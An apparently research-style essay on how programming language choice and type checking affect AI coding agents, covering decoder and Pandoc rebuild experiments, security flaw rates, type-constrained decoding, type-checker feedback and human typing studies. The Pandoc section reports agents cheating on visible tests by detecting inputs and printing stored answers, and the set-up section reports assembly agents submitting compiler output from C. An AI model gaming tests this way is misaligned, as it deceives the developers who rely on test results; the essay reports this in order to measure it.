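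A decoder cost roughly $20, far more than Endoh's miniature Git did. Hiring professionals to write the same decoder repeatedly in every language would be too expensive, which is one reason experiments on types with human programmers have used much smaller tasks.

The agents worked at two settings, medium effort and ultra effort, which lets them work much longer. At medium effort, the results resembled Endoh's. Leaving aside the obscure languages, the dynamic languages formed a group with higher scores and lower costs than the static ones. This pattern disappeared at ultra effort. A couple of static languages had the best results, and the better results included more static languages than dynamic ones. A recommendation based only on the medium-effort results would not have held at ultra effort.

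Some scores at ultra effort were close to the maximum, which makes it harder to tell good languages apart. The large cost ratios seen with tiny programs had mostly disappeared, except in assembly, a notation for a processor's individual instructions, and in relatively obscure languages. J, which had done best in the token counts, was not an economical choice here.

More popular languages tended to produce better and cheaper decoders, but the correlation was weak to moderate. The experimenter suggests that AI companies may put little effort into creating training exercises for obscure languages. The result does not fit the idea that a large amount of bad public code makes a language a poor choice for models. PHP has a reputation for bad public code, but the experiment did not show that this made its results worse.

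Clojure shows how one small detail can decide a language's score. A byte, the basic unit of a compressed file, has 256 possible values. The Java platform numbers them from −128 to 127 instead of from 0 to 255, and Clojure's ordinary conversion function rejects anything outside that range:

```clojure
(byte 200)             ; stops with an error
(unchecked-byte 200)   ; gives -56, the same byte in Java's numbering
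```

A decoder routinely handles bytes above 127. At medium effort, 36 of the 40 Clojure programs failed tests because they misused the conversion. At ultra effort, 5 of 40 did. This weakness in the model's Clojure would probably affect other programs that work with raw bytes, but it is very weak evidence of how well the model would write a web server in the language. A developer whose tests included bytes above 127 would notice the error at once, and the agent would fix it with a few more tokens.

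### Pandoc scored on holdout tests

The other experiment used Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats such as web pages, Word files and LaTeX. It adapted a task from *ProgramBench* (2026), which tests whether models can rebuild existing programs from scratch. According to *SpecFirst* (2026), the benchmark gives an agent a command-line program's documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read, then scores the agent's version on hidden tests. It includes 200 programs, with a median of 770 tests per program.

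In the adapted version, the agents received these materials and a set of tests, and a separate holdout set determined their scores. The holdout tests were necessary because agents cheated on the visible ones, even when told not to. Some programs recognised a test's input and printed the stored answer. Others imitated the structure of the tests more loosely, so it was hard to say where cheating began.

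Telling the agents about the holdout tests worked better. Before they were told, several had passed 100% of the visible tests with code that was useless on anything else. Afterwards, no agent passed all the visible tests after one turn at ultra effort, but the holdout scores were substantially higher. Wu and colleagues, whose agents could see every test, found only two cases of cheating on their much smaller problems. Agents may be more likely to cheat on larger tasks, since hard-coding a few answers saves far more work in a document converter than in a short program.

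Again, neither typing style had a clear advantage in score or cost. Clojure did much better than it had with zstd, largely because converting documents rarely requires the byte conversion that caused its failures there. Assembly did much worse, unsurprisingly for a program that mostly handles text. Popular languages again tended to do better.

Haskell showed no sign of being the best choice for either task, although enthusiasts argue that models now make it practical to use powerful but difficult languages. This is more telling because the original Pandoc is written in Haskell, so any of its source code the model had memorised should have helped most in that language.

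Before looking at the results, the experimenter wrote down several predictions, and a reader of the draft added another:

| Prediction | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The general claim that dynamic languages are better for models will not hold | 95% | Correct |
| The advantage of very terse languages such as J will not hold | 98% | Correct |
| Static languages will be somewhat better at ultra effort | 60% | Unclear, but more likely wrong |
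| Dynamic languages do better on small programs, and static ones overtake them as programs grow (the reader's prediction) | Not stated | Not supported |

The last prediction needs a better test. Pandoc is a much larger task than zstd, and static languages showed no clear gain on it relative to other languages. But the tasks also differed in how they were specified, since one came with a precise specification and no tests and the other came with many tests. A fair test of the effect of size would compare small and large programs of the same kind, presented in the same way.

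*MirrorCode* comes closer to such a design. The research organisation Epoch AI built it with METR, which evaluates AI systems. Agents have to rebuild 25 programs of different sizes, with holdout tests and a choice of six languages. The larger tasks are much bigger than a miniature Git. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of Go in 14 hours for $251, passing all but one of 2,001 tests. For its leaderboard, Epoch AI generally has agents write each program in both Go and Ada, a language with much less public code. Comparing the Go and Ada scores at each program size would show whether the gap between a common and a rare language widens as programs grow.

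### A hundred faults in the set-up

The zstd and Pandoc experiments are informal, and their author expects them to contain undiscovered errors. Coding agents built the test environments, and every minute of checking turned up at least one more fault. The author had the agents fix over 100 faults, counting a fault once for each language it affected.

Many of these faults would have changed the ranking. The Rust environment lacked the standard tools for formatting and checking code. The Haskell agents were told to avoid a library that programmers normally use for handling bytes. The version of Zig, a newer alternative to C, was badly out of date. The assembly agents at first wrote their programs in C and submitted the assembly code that a compiler produced from them, which made assembly look about as easy as the other languages.

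Only about 10% of the agents passed one of the removed tests, and the official zstd program failed it too, because the specification was ambiguous about an unusual case. Agents writing in some languages passed it much more often than agents writing in others. Keeping the test would have raised the scores of those languages because their agents had guessed one reading of an unclear sentence.

In a third experiment, on the rules of the board game Guards of Atlantis 2, the agents scored approximately zero in every language because the instructions were unclear. The game's cards contain phrases that players must sometimes take literally and sometimes not. For example, one card allows a repeat attack on "a different enemy hero", which seems to imply that the first target must be a hero too, but the designer did not mean that. When instructions are this unclear, as many real customer requests are,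 the choice of language makes no difference until somebody has worked out what the program should do.

With only two usable tasks, a decompressor and a document converter, the experiments can't establish which language is best, but they do provide good counterexamples to general rules. A rule such as "dynamic languages are cheaper for models" should hold for both tasks, and it failed when the agents had more time.

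### Memory errors that the tests missed

In C and C++, the programmer is responsible for keeping the program within the memory that belongs to a piece of data. If a program tries to read the eleventh element of a ten-element list, Python and ordinary Rust code stop with an error, but a C program may continue with whatever is stored there. An attacker can sometimes exploit this kind of mistake to read secret data or take control of the program.

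Ordinary tests often miss these errors because they use well-formed input. The experimenter had an agent check the Pandoc programs for memory errors, and it found them in every C version and all but one of the C++ versions. One of the C programs read outside its memory when given a LaTeX table that broke off in the middle, an error the holdout tests had not revealed. A similar check of the zstd decoders, with 4,000 random inputs each, found no errors, but it was too brief to show that they were safe.

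Requesting the check took only a few seconds, so an agent could probably find and repair many of these errors with little human work. The experimenter estimates that the extra tokens would make the C and C++ versions of Pandoc considerably more expensive than the Rust version. In Endoh's benchmark, C cost more than Rust even without such a check ($0.74 compared with $0.54).

### Security flaws by language

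Programs in every language can have security flaws that don't involve memory. Veracode, which sells security testing, regularly measures how often models introduce four of them: SQL injection, in which a user's text runs as a database command; cross-site scripting, in which it runs as code in another person's browser; log injection, in which it forges entries in a program's records; and weak encryption. Its prompts ask for ordinary functions and don't mention security.

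In its October edition, Veracode (2026) reported an average pass rate of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) breaks the results down by language, with only 31% of the Java programs passing, compared with 57% to 64% in Python, JavaScript and C#. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) had reported similar rates in July, 30% for Java and 63% for Python.

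It is unclear why Java scored low, and the evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests. According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), the test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of language and flaw, so only 20 are in Java. If October's edition used the same design, a few unusually risky tasks could have lowered all 18 models' Java scores.

Vonk also noticed that the averages don't agree. Scores average 62.1% across the 18 models, 52.9% across the four languages and 50.4% across the four kinds of flaw. With equal numbers of tasks in each combination, the three averages should be identical. Veracode may have weighted the results or used different sets of models, but it has not explained the difference. Java's gap of at least 26 points is too large to dismiss on these grounds, though its exact size is uncertain. Veracode also has a commercial interest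 in the results, from which it concludes that a mid-tier model with its scanner beats a top model without one.

The order of languages also varies between academic comparisons. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) tested five models on ten scenarios in four languages. JavaScript had the highest share of programs with weaknesses and Go the lowest. Java's share was also high, at 70% for GPT-5 and 87% for GPT-4.1.

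In the largest of these studies, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) collected 380,800 programs from 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, for 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. They ran each program on ordinary inputs to check that it worked, because a program that does nothing has no security flaws. They also ran attacks on each program instead of searching its code for suspicious patterns, because a pattern search can miss flaws or report harmless code.

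C had the highest vulnerability rate for most models. Go and C++ had the next highest rates, above JavaScript and Python, although Go had done best in the ten-scenario study. The tasks are not fully matched across languages, since 119 tasks can't be divided equally among five languages, and some of the weaknesses, such as reading outside a program's memory, are typical of C.

The results for single weaknesses are more useful than the ranking. For tasks that require checking a digital signature, which shows that data comes from the claimed sender, the vulnerability rate was 73% in Go, 71% in C and only 4% in Python. Go protects programmers from most memory errors, so memory safety cannot explain why it did about as badly as C. The libraries may explain more, because Santos de Moura and colleagues found that models use whichever method the prompt or the library offers. If the standard function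 performs the whole check, the model's code is safe without any special care.

Human programmers also do poorly in C. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared code written by models with code written by people. In Python and Java, the models produced 1.4 to 6.5 times as many vulnerable samples as the human programmers. In C, the human code had more issues per vulnerable function than any studied model's code.

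Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend that a team that has already chosen its language put secure library functions in the model's prompt and repeat the security checks whenever the model changes. Some of the newest commercial models had reintroduced memory and integer errors that their predecessors avoided.

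## Type checking while the model writes

Turning type checking on or off within one language isolates the effect of types better than comparing languages does. Endoh did this with mypy and Steep. The checkers raised the cost, and they could not improve the test results because the agents already passed every test without them. Other experiments leave more room for improvement. Some block ill-typed code (code that a type checker would reject) as the model generates it. Others let an agent write code without this restriction and then show it the type errors.

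### Blocking ill-typed code one token at a time

Nothing in ordinary generation stops a model from choosing a token that makes a type error inevitable. *Constrained decoding* adds a filter. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built one for TypeScript, which handles each token in three steps:

1. The model computes its probabilities as usual, and the software picks a token.
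2. The filter adds this token to the program so far and works out whether some continuation would produce a complete, well-typed program.
3. If so, the token stays. If not, the software sets its probability to zero and picks again.

An ordinary type checker can't do the second step because it is built for finished programs and would report an error in almost any half-written line. Mündler and colleagues therefore wrote their own checker, about 11,000 lines of Python, that handles unfinished code.

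One of their examples is a function that tests whether a text contains a whole number. The model has written this much:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
    const num = Number(text);
    return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

`Number(text)` turns the text into a number, so `num` is a number. But in TypeScript, the first argument of `parseInt` has to be text. The line isn't lost yet, because the expression that starts with `num` can still continue. These are five ways to go on:

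| Continuation | Syntax filter | Type filter | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | rejects | rejects | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | accepts | rejects | There is no variable called `number` |
| `()` | accepts | rejects | `num` is not a function |
| `, 10)` | accepts | rejects | The first argument would be a number |
| `.toString()` | accepts | accepts | It turns the number into text |

The filter finds the last option by searching through types. It starts from `number`, the type of `num`, and checks what a program can do with a number. One possibility is to access `toString`, a function that returns text. `parseInt` needs text, so the filter lets the model continue with `.toString`. Without the filter, the model CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, and the program did not compile. With it, the model wrote `.toString()`.

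Such a search could go on forever, because some functions return ever more complex types. The filter therefore stops searching when types become very complex, so it occasionally rejects valid code. It rarely has to intervene. For Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model tested, the first token picked was acceptable 99.4% of the time. Checking every token still raised the typical generation time by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, though a faster implementation could reduce this.

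### Far fewer compile errors, slightly more correct programs

Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on the TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP from *MultiPL-E*. The models wrote functions from a description, translated them from Python, and repaired programs that did not compile. The researchers estimated the most a syntax filter could achieve by assuming that it would make every program with a syntax error compile.

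When the models wrote functions from a description, the type filter reduced compile errors by an average of 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. A perfect syntax filter would have reduced them by only 9% and 5%.

The number of correct programs rose much less, by an average of 3.5% for writing, 5% for translation and 37% for repair. These are relative increases. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval. The repair figure is large partly because the models started low. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, went from 11.6% to 20.9%.

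The published percentages can be converted into numbers of programs, which show why the two gains differ. Each model wrote four programs for each of the 159 HumanEval problems, or 636 in total:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect programs without the filter | 451 | 130 |
| Of these, programs that did not compile | 103 | 17 |
| Programs that did not compile with the filter | 44 | 2 |
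| Additional programs that compile | 59 | 15 |
| Additional correct programs | 7 | 14 |

Most of the incorrect programs compiled but gave wrong results, which a type filter can't prevent. The filter did prevent type errors in 59 of Gemma's programs, but only 7 of those worked, since Gemma's type errors usually came with other mistakes. Qwen's type errors were mostly slips in otherwise correct solutions, but there were too few of them for the filter to help much.

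### When the filter blocks valid code

The filter does not support all of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues used it only on programs that had failed to compile without it and kept the rest unchanged. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a complete filter might achieve, but it means the filter could not break a program that already worked.

A year later, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same filter to every program. They tested the same six models on HumanEval and two of them on MBPP, with ten runs at each of three levels of randomness. The models wrote more correct programs without the filter in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and randomness level, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. At the lowest level of randomness, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the HumanEval problems without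 the filter and 72.3% with it.

For example, in one program by Gemma 2 2B, a function that counts palindromes calls a helper named `isPalindrome`, which the program defines further down. TypeScript allows this, but the filter checks code from top to bottom and rejects names that haven't been defined yet. After the model wrote `is`, the filter blocked `isPalindrome`, and the model continued with `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting program had no type errors but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time. Of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without the filter, the filter would have rejected 982, almost a quarter.

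Biagiola and colleagues tested whether a complete filter would help by switching to TOML, a configuration file format with a grammar simple enough for a filter to cover fully. With the complete grammar, the share of files that exactly matched the right answer rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5 32B. It stayed at 62.5% for a newer model, Qwen3-Coder-Next. When they changed one rule so that the filter no longer allowed a space before an equals sign, Qwen3-Coder-Next's share dropped to 1.9%, mostly because the model ran out of time.

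A filter that accepts the whole language can therefore help a weak model a lot, but one that rejects even a trivial part of it can ruin a stronger model's results. The TOML filter checked only syntax, however, so a complete type filter for a language like TypeScript remains untested.

Most developers can't currently use such a filter. Mündler and colleagues point out that commercial services return the chosen tokens but not the full list of token probabilities, so the provider would have to build the filter into its own system. In practice, agents write code first and see type errors afterwards.

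### GitHub's 94% and Ronacher's doubts

The best-known number in this debate comes from a 2025 study on TypeScript, in which 94% of the compile errors in model-written code were type errors. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* cites the study in arguing that types catch the kind of surprise AI-generated code can introduce, and it invites readers to imagine that "94% of your failures went away".

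This figure comes from Mündler and colleagues, and it is a share of compile errors, not of all errors. When their models wrote functions from a description, about 2,545 programs were incorrect across both benchmarks, and only 540 of those did not compile, so type errors accounted for roughly a fifth of the failures. The figure also doesn't show that a typed language prevents mistakes, because most programs that a type checker rejects would fail without it too, as Cassano and colleagues found for TypeScript.

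GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* gives a technical reason why models should do better with types. A JavaScript variable can hold anything, whereas declaring `x: string` in TypeScript immediately rules out every operation that doesn't work on text. The type checker rejects those operations, but a model can still write them, as CodeLlama did when it passed a number to `parseInt`. The declaration may make such mistakes less likely, but models did no better in statically typed languages in *MultiPL-E* and *Multi-LCB*.

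GitHub also cites TypeScript's popularity as evidence. TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub in August 2025, with 66% more contributors than a year earlier. But GitHub attributes part of the growth to web frameworks that set up new projects in TypeScript by default, and popularity is a poor measure of how reliable the code is.

Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, likes typed languages, but his *In Support Of Shitty Types* (2025) reported that agents did worse in informal tests when type checking was part of their loop. An agent would get its code running, check the types only much later, and then fill its context with attempts to fix the errors. Checking after every edit used even more of the context.

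Complicated types made this worse. The agents could only guess at the types in TanStack Router, a TypeScript library for moving between the pages of a web application. Python's type checkers also follow different rules from one another. Go worked well because its types are simple and its compiler always enforces them. Ronacher's complaint is therefore more about late or confusing errors than about static typing.

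Six months later, Ronacher (2026) wrote in *A Language For Agents* that he often used JavaScript where he would once have chosen Python, because "the agent does much better with TypeScript". He still complained that TypeScript code can often run even though it fails the type check, which misleads agents about whether they have finished. Both posts give one experienced user's impressions, without measurements, and the models he used improved between the two. Even so, the posts suggest testing how much detail an error message should contain and when an agent should see it.

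### More detailed error messages

Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, tested the effect of detail. They took ten programs of 54 to 113 lines in Shplait, a small teaching language that can run with its type checker on or off. They made six faulty versions of each program, each with a single type error, for a total of 60. Each error made at least five tests fail, so that an agent could find it without a type checker.

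The agents got one of four kinds of feedback. With the type checker off, they saw only failed tests. With it on, they saw either the two types that conflicted, usually with no location, or the types and the place where the checker had noticed the conflict, or the types and every expression that had contributed to it. In all four cases, they also saw any tests that still failed once the types were right. These are the shares of faulty programs that they repaired, in percent:

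| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests only | 33.5 | 92.8 | 62.8 |
| Conflicting types | 41.7 | 93.3 | 54.0 |
| Types and location | 47.8 | 94.2 | 65.8 |
| Types and all related expressions | 52.8 | 95.7 | 69.7 |

The most detailed messages helped the small Qwen model a lot. Claude Haiku gained only three points because it could repair nearly everything from the failed tests alone. The last column is for programs in which Krishnamurthi and Flatt had replaced every name with two meaningless letters. For those programs, a message that gave only the conflicting types was less useful than no type checker.

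The experiment's conditions were as favourable to type checking as possible, because every fault was a type error and the agents knew this from the prompt. The experiment therefore shows how best to report a type error, but not how much a type checker helps with ordinary programming, where many faults are not type errors.

Krishnamurthi and Flatt also tested the saying that if a program type-checks, it probably works. In 872 of the Qwen trials with the type checker on, the agent's final program had no type errors, and 854 of those programs (97.9%) passed every test. They note that this may reflect the experiment's design, since the programs started with only one fault.

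The true figure could also be lower. The 18 exceptions match the number of agents that ran out of time with tests still failing. About 900 other trials ended for different reasons, usually because the agent had used up its allowed corrections. The published breakdown doesn't show how many of those programs type-checked. If a tenth of them did, the figure would fall from 98% to 89%.

### Meta's experiment with and without a type checker

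The Meta team that develops Pyrefly, a type checker for Python, tested type checking on more realistic work and presented its results at a Python conference in May 2026. Pyrefly's *Talk: Type Checking in Agentic Workflows* describes how agents worked on real software tasks with and without a type checker, and how tests determined whether they had succeeded. The *PyCon US 2026 Typing Summit Recap* on bernat.tech adds some exact figures.

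| | Meta's internal benchmark | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Type annotations in the code | Many | Few |
| Type checker | Pyre, Pyrefly's predecessor | Pyrefly |
| Models | Claude Opus | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.3 |
| Success without type checker | 79.6% | Not given |
| Success with type checker | 83.9% | No meaningful change |

On Meta's own code, the agents with a type checker also took 21% fewer steps and finished 14% faster. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of issues from open-source projects such as Django and Matplotlib, type errors led these agents to fix imports and missing attributes in nearby code instead of the bug they had been given.

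The comparison within each benchmark is fairly clean, because the team used a very simple agent of its own to keep other tools from affecting the results. But the two benchmarks differ in the models, the type checker and the code as well as in the number of annotations. The team's explanation is that type checking helps only in well-typed code. This fits what the agents did, but Claude Opus might also be better than the other models at ignoring irrelevant errors. Running the same agents on the same projects with the annotations removed would settle this.

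The gain of 4.3 points could also be partly due to chance. The transcript doesn't include the number of tasks. If the runs with and without a type checker were independent, it would take about 620 of each for a difference this size to be statistically significant, or fewer if the analysis compared results task by task. The team has an interest in showing that type checkers are useful. But it reported that its current product, Pyrefly, made no difference on the public benchmark, and the gain came from the older tool that Pyrefly is replacing.

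### When and how the agent sees the errors

The Meta team found that how it delivered the errors mattered at least as much as the errors themselves. Telling a model that it could run the type checker was not enough, because it usually didn't, so the team's software ran the checker automatically after every edit. The models' failure to run the checker fits the results of Du and colleagues, whose agents often broke a file and never compiled it again.

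Even then, the models mostly ignored errors that came in the same message as the confirmation of an edit, but acted on the same errors when they came in a separate message. When the check ran only at the end of the task, the models never went back to fix what it found. Reports of zero errors also helped, because without them the models kept searching the code to verify their edits.

Ronacher had also seen agents struggle with late checks, but expected a check after every edit to waste context. These findings partly address that concern, since frequent checks in Meta's code came with fewer steps overall. The agents may not have used fewer tokens, though, because each step also included the checker's report.

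The right amount of feedback depends on the model. Claude fixed whatever errors it was shown, which helped in clean code but did harm in code with many unrelated errors. GPT kept to its task and ignored type errors unless the software forced it to deal with them. The team expects this behavior to change with newer models.

One way to avoid distracting an agent is to hide old errors. If a project already has 40 type errors and an edit adds one, an unfiltered report lists 41, only one of which the agent caused. In *Type Errors for Better Agent-Assisted Development*, a PyCon DE talk from April 2026, a Pyrefly developer recommends silencing all existing errors with a single command before an agent starts work. This might have helped on SWE-bench Verified, but the talk doesn't report a test of it.

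The same talk recommends a setting in Claude Code that runs the type checker whenever the agent is about to finish. This seems to contradict the finding that a final check is too late, but the setting may differ because it sends the errors back to the agent before it can stop. A team can easily try both on its own code.

### Looking up types and references

Types can also help an agent navigate a project, but Ronacher saw no meaningful benefit from giving agents access to a language server, a program that provides a code editor with information such as where a function is defined or which lines call it. The speaker at PyCon DE advised against giving agents a language server because it uses more tokens than running the type checker as a command.

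In a small study, *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, Xu (2026) compared agents' token use with a language server and with ordinary text search. The agents had to name the files that needed changes for six issues from a Python library. With the language server, Claude Opus 4.8 used 6% more tokens per success and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 118% more. Only the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, used fewer tokens per success, by 26%.

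The language server did better when Opus had to list every call to a function. All the calls Opus listed with it were real, compared with 76% with text search, although Opus found only about two thirds of the real calls either way. The benefit depended more on the names in the code than on the programming language. In one TypeScript project, functions had names like `html` and `stream`, which also occur in comments and elsewhere in the code, and only half of the calls Opus found with text search were real. There, the language server improved accuracy considerably and reduced token use by 12%. In another TypeScript project, where the names were distinctive, it did not improve accuracy.

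Text search was clearly better than a language server for renaming a function across several files. Agents that used text search completed every rename, while those with a basic language server failed three quarters of them because they missed a call. An improved server did better but still fell short of text search, because a complete rename also has to change comments and strings, which a language server doesn't list as references.

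## Experiments on how people read and repair code

An agent can run a type checker after every edit, but a person approving its work still needs to read the code. Advice about which languages make code easier to read is much older than language models. Some of it comes from arguments about how people think and some from experiments with programmers.

### Dijkstra's argument against jumps

Edsger Dijkstra's *A Case against the GO TO Statement* (1968) is the best-known argument of this kind. Many early languages let a program jump from one line to almost any other with a `go to` statement. Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, points out that programmers write a text, but the process that takes place when a computer runs it has to be right. He argues that people grasp fixed relations better than they picture a process unfolding in time, so a language should make the text correspond to the process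 as closely as possible.

Dijkstra asks what somebody would need to know to stop a program and find the same point again later. If the program runs from top to bottom, knowing the line is enough, even if some lines are conditional. If it calls functions, the person also needs to know which calls are unfinished. Inside a loop, they also need the number of the current pass. These coordinates come from the program's structure, so the programmer does not have to maintain them.

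A reader needs coordinates for a program's progress because a variable's value can be interpreted only at a particular point in the process. In Dijkstra's example, a program counts the people in a room by adding one to `n` whenever somebody enters. After a person enters but before the program does the addition, `n` is one too low. With unrestricted jumps, the only coordinate that always works is the number of steps since the program started, and it is extremely hard to say at which step numbers `n` is one too low.

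This C code adds up `n` prices using jumps:

```c
    i = 0;
    total = 0;
next:
    if (i == n) goto done;
    total = total + price[i];
    i = i + 1;
    goto next;
done:
```

A structured loop does the same:

```c
total = 0;
for (i = 0; i < n; i = i + 1) {
    total = total + price[i];
}
```

A reader can check the loop for a list of any length, without running it, by using an *invariant*. An invariant is a statement that is true every time the program reaches a certain point. Here, whenever the program is about to compare `i` with `n`, `total` is the sum of the first `i` prices. This is true at the start, when `i` and `total` are both zero. Each pass adds the next price to `total` and then increases `i` by one, so it is true again at the next comparison. The loop ends when `i` equals `n`, so `total` is then the sum of all the prices.

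The version with jumps has the same invariant, but only if nothing else in the function jumps to `next`. Suppose these lines come fifty lines later:

```c
total = total - discount;
if (more_items) goto next;
```

The program can now reach `next` with a total that is too low. A reader has to search the whole function for such jumps before trusting the invariant. If the language has no `goto`, the structured loop can only be entered through its first line, so a reader can check the invariant by reading just the loop.

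In *A Case Against the GOTO*, Wulf stated the conclusion more cautiously. He argued that some jumps are harmless, and that these fall into a few cases that a language can cover with special constructs. Python, Java and Rust all have `break` for leaving a loop early, and none of them has a general `goto`, so the original dispute hardly affects the choice between them. Many arguments for static typing still rely on the wider idea that a language can help readers by ruling things out.

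Dijkstra observed that better programmers used fewer `go to` statements, but he offered no experiment, and the pattern could simply mean that skilled people avoid them. Researchers who test such ideas on people must choose what to measure. Suppose the loop above contains `i <= n` by mistake and reads one price too many. An experiment could measure how fast people read the loop, whether they correctly predict its result, whether they notice the fault without a hint, or how long they take to fix it after a test has failed. People can read quickly and still be wrong, and someone who can repair a known fault might never have noticed it alone. Reviewers mainly need to notice faults, but most of the experiments below measure something else.

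### Java and Groovy with 33 programmers

The most detailed experiment on static typing compared Java with Groovy, a dynamically typed language that can be used as Java without type annotations. Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability*, recruited 36 people, 30 of them students, and 33 finished. Each participant did nine tasks in both languages, and about half started in Java. The researchers measured the time until all the tests passed.

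The researchers disguised the program so that participants would not recognise the tasks the second time. The Groovy version was a small video game of about 1,300 lines. The Java version had the same structure, but new names made it look like an e-mail client.

Five tasks required participants to find and use between two and twelve unfamiliar classes, the building blocks of a Java program. Two tasks contained type errors, such as two arguments in the wrong order. The other two contained semantic errors, meaning that the types were right but the behaviour was wrong. In one of these, a missing call left the player on two squares of the board at once. These are the median times in seconds:

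| Task | Java | Groovy |
|---|---|---|
| Type error 1 | 197 | 813 |
| Type error 2 | 116 | 750 |
| Semantic error 1 | 1,015 | 639 |
| Semantic error 2 | 293 | 282 |
| Use 2 classes | 480 | 575 |
| Use 4 classes | 567 | 562 |
| Use 6 classes | 711 | 1,010 |
| Use 8 classes | 716 | 880 |
| Use 12 classes | 671 | 1,046 |

Participants fixed the type errors four to six times as fast in Java as in Groovy. The Java compiler reported the errors before the program ran, whereas the Groovy program crashed later, sometimes far from the mistake. Participants were also faster in Java on four of the five tasks with unfamiliar classes.

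For the semantic errors, Hanenberg and colleagues found no consistent difference. Participants were faster in whichever language they used second, so practice had a larger effect than the language. The researchers acknowledge that practice may have hidden a real difference, so the result does not show that the languages are equally good. An earlier experiment by two members of the same research group, with 31 participants, similarly found that participants were faster in Java for type errors but not for semantic ones.

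Java's advantage with unfamiliar classes probably comes partly from its type annotations, which document the class a function expects. The researchers had removed other clues by choosing variable names that did not reveal types and providing no other documentation. Luu's *Literature review on the benefits of static types* describes a related experiment in which 20 participants worked with type names that no type checker verified. The names alone made participants faster, but a single wrong name made them slower than having no type names. A type checker therefore also helps readers by keeping type annotations accurate.

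The benefit of static typing might also come from better tools, since editors can use types to suggest the next word (code completion). *To Type or Not to Type* (2021), an article on It Will Never Work in Theory, a website that summarises software research, cites a 2015 study that tested this and found that code completion did not account for the benefit.

### Luu's objection

Luu, who also ran the Zstandard and Pandoc experiments with coding agents, objects that the tasks were too simple. Hanenberg and colleagues deliberately avoided loops and recursion (functions that call themselves) because these would have increased the differences between participants. Luu concludes that all the faults were trivial and, in a 2026 post, calls the result meaningless for the problems that take up a professional's time. The experiment also left out following a process through time, which Dijkstra considered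 the hardest part of programming for people.

This objection is strong against any general claim that static types make software easier to maintain, but weaker against the narrower result about type errors. Luu notes that differences between participants were larger than differences between languages in all but two tasks, and those two involved type errors that caused a crash somewhere else in the program. A fourfold difference in such tasks is unlikely to disappear in programs that contain loops. But coding agents with a compiler now fix many of these errors before a person sees the code, so this advantage may help reviewers less than it helped the participants.

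The case for static typing is no clearer on longer tasks. Hanenberg and colleagues summarise another experiment, in which 49 people spent an average of 27 hours writing two components that analyse program text. Those using dynamic typing finished the first component significantly faster, and the two groups did not differ significantly in the number of tests passed for the second.

Differences between people make such effects hard to measure. The Shape of Code's *Evidence for the benefits of strong typing, where is it* (2014) re-examined an experiment with two C compilers, only one of which checked the arguments of function calls. Participants took around 10% longer without the check. The variation between participants was about five times as large as this effect, and the order in which they used the compilers made a difference of around 30%.

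### Fifteen percent of public JavaScript bugs

Researchers can also estimate the value of type checking by testing whether a type checker would have reported real bugs from the past. In *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), Gao, Bird and Barr randomly sampled 400 fixed bugs from 398 public JavaScript projects. For each bug, they restored the code from before the fix, added type annotations around the faulty lines and ran two type checkers, TypeScript and Facebook's Flow.

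One of their illustrations is a function that should add two numbers:

```javascript
function addNumbers(x, y) {
    return x + y;
}
console.log(addNumbers(3, "0"));
```

JavaScript turns the 3 into text and prints `30` without an error. If the programmer declares `x` and `y` as numbers, both type checkers reject the last line.

Each checker detected 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 18.5%. Together they detected 63. TypeScript caught 22 of its 60 only because version 2.0 had introduced strict checks for missing values, like the unknown item in the price function. So the benefit of static typing depends heavily on what the type system checks. Java, for example, is statically typed but ordinarily lets a variable of any class hold a missing value.

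Gao and colleagues consider 15% an underestimate, because all these bugs had already reached a public repository, often after testing and review, and type checkers catch many others while the programmer is still writing the code. The figure could also be too high, because the researchers knew where each bug was and how the developers had fixed it. They tried to add only annotations that would also fit the correct program, but a developer without this knowledge might have chosen looser types that let the bug through.

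Most of the remaining bugs had nothing to do with types. Of the 337 that neither checker detected, 78% were failures to implement the specification properly, a category that would include a wrong sign in a discount. Others involved text with the wrong content, such as a faulty web address. Type errors also caused only a small share of the failures in the TypeScript programs that Mündler and colleagues collected from language models. The two samples are too different to show that people and models make the same mistakes, but in both, a perfect type checker would have left most of the faults for a reviewer to find.

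### Languages and bugs on GitHub

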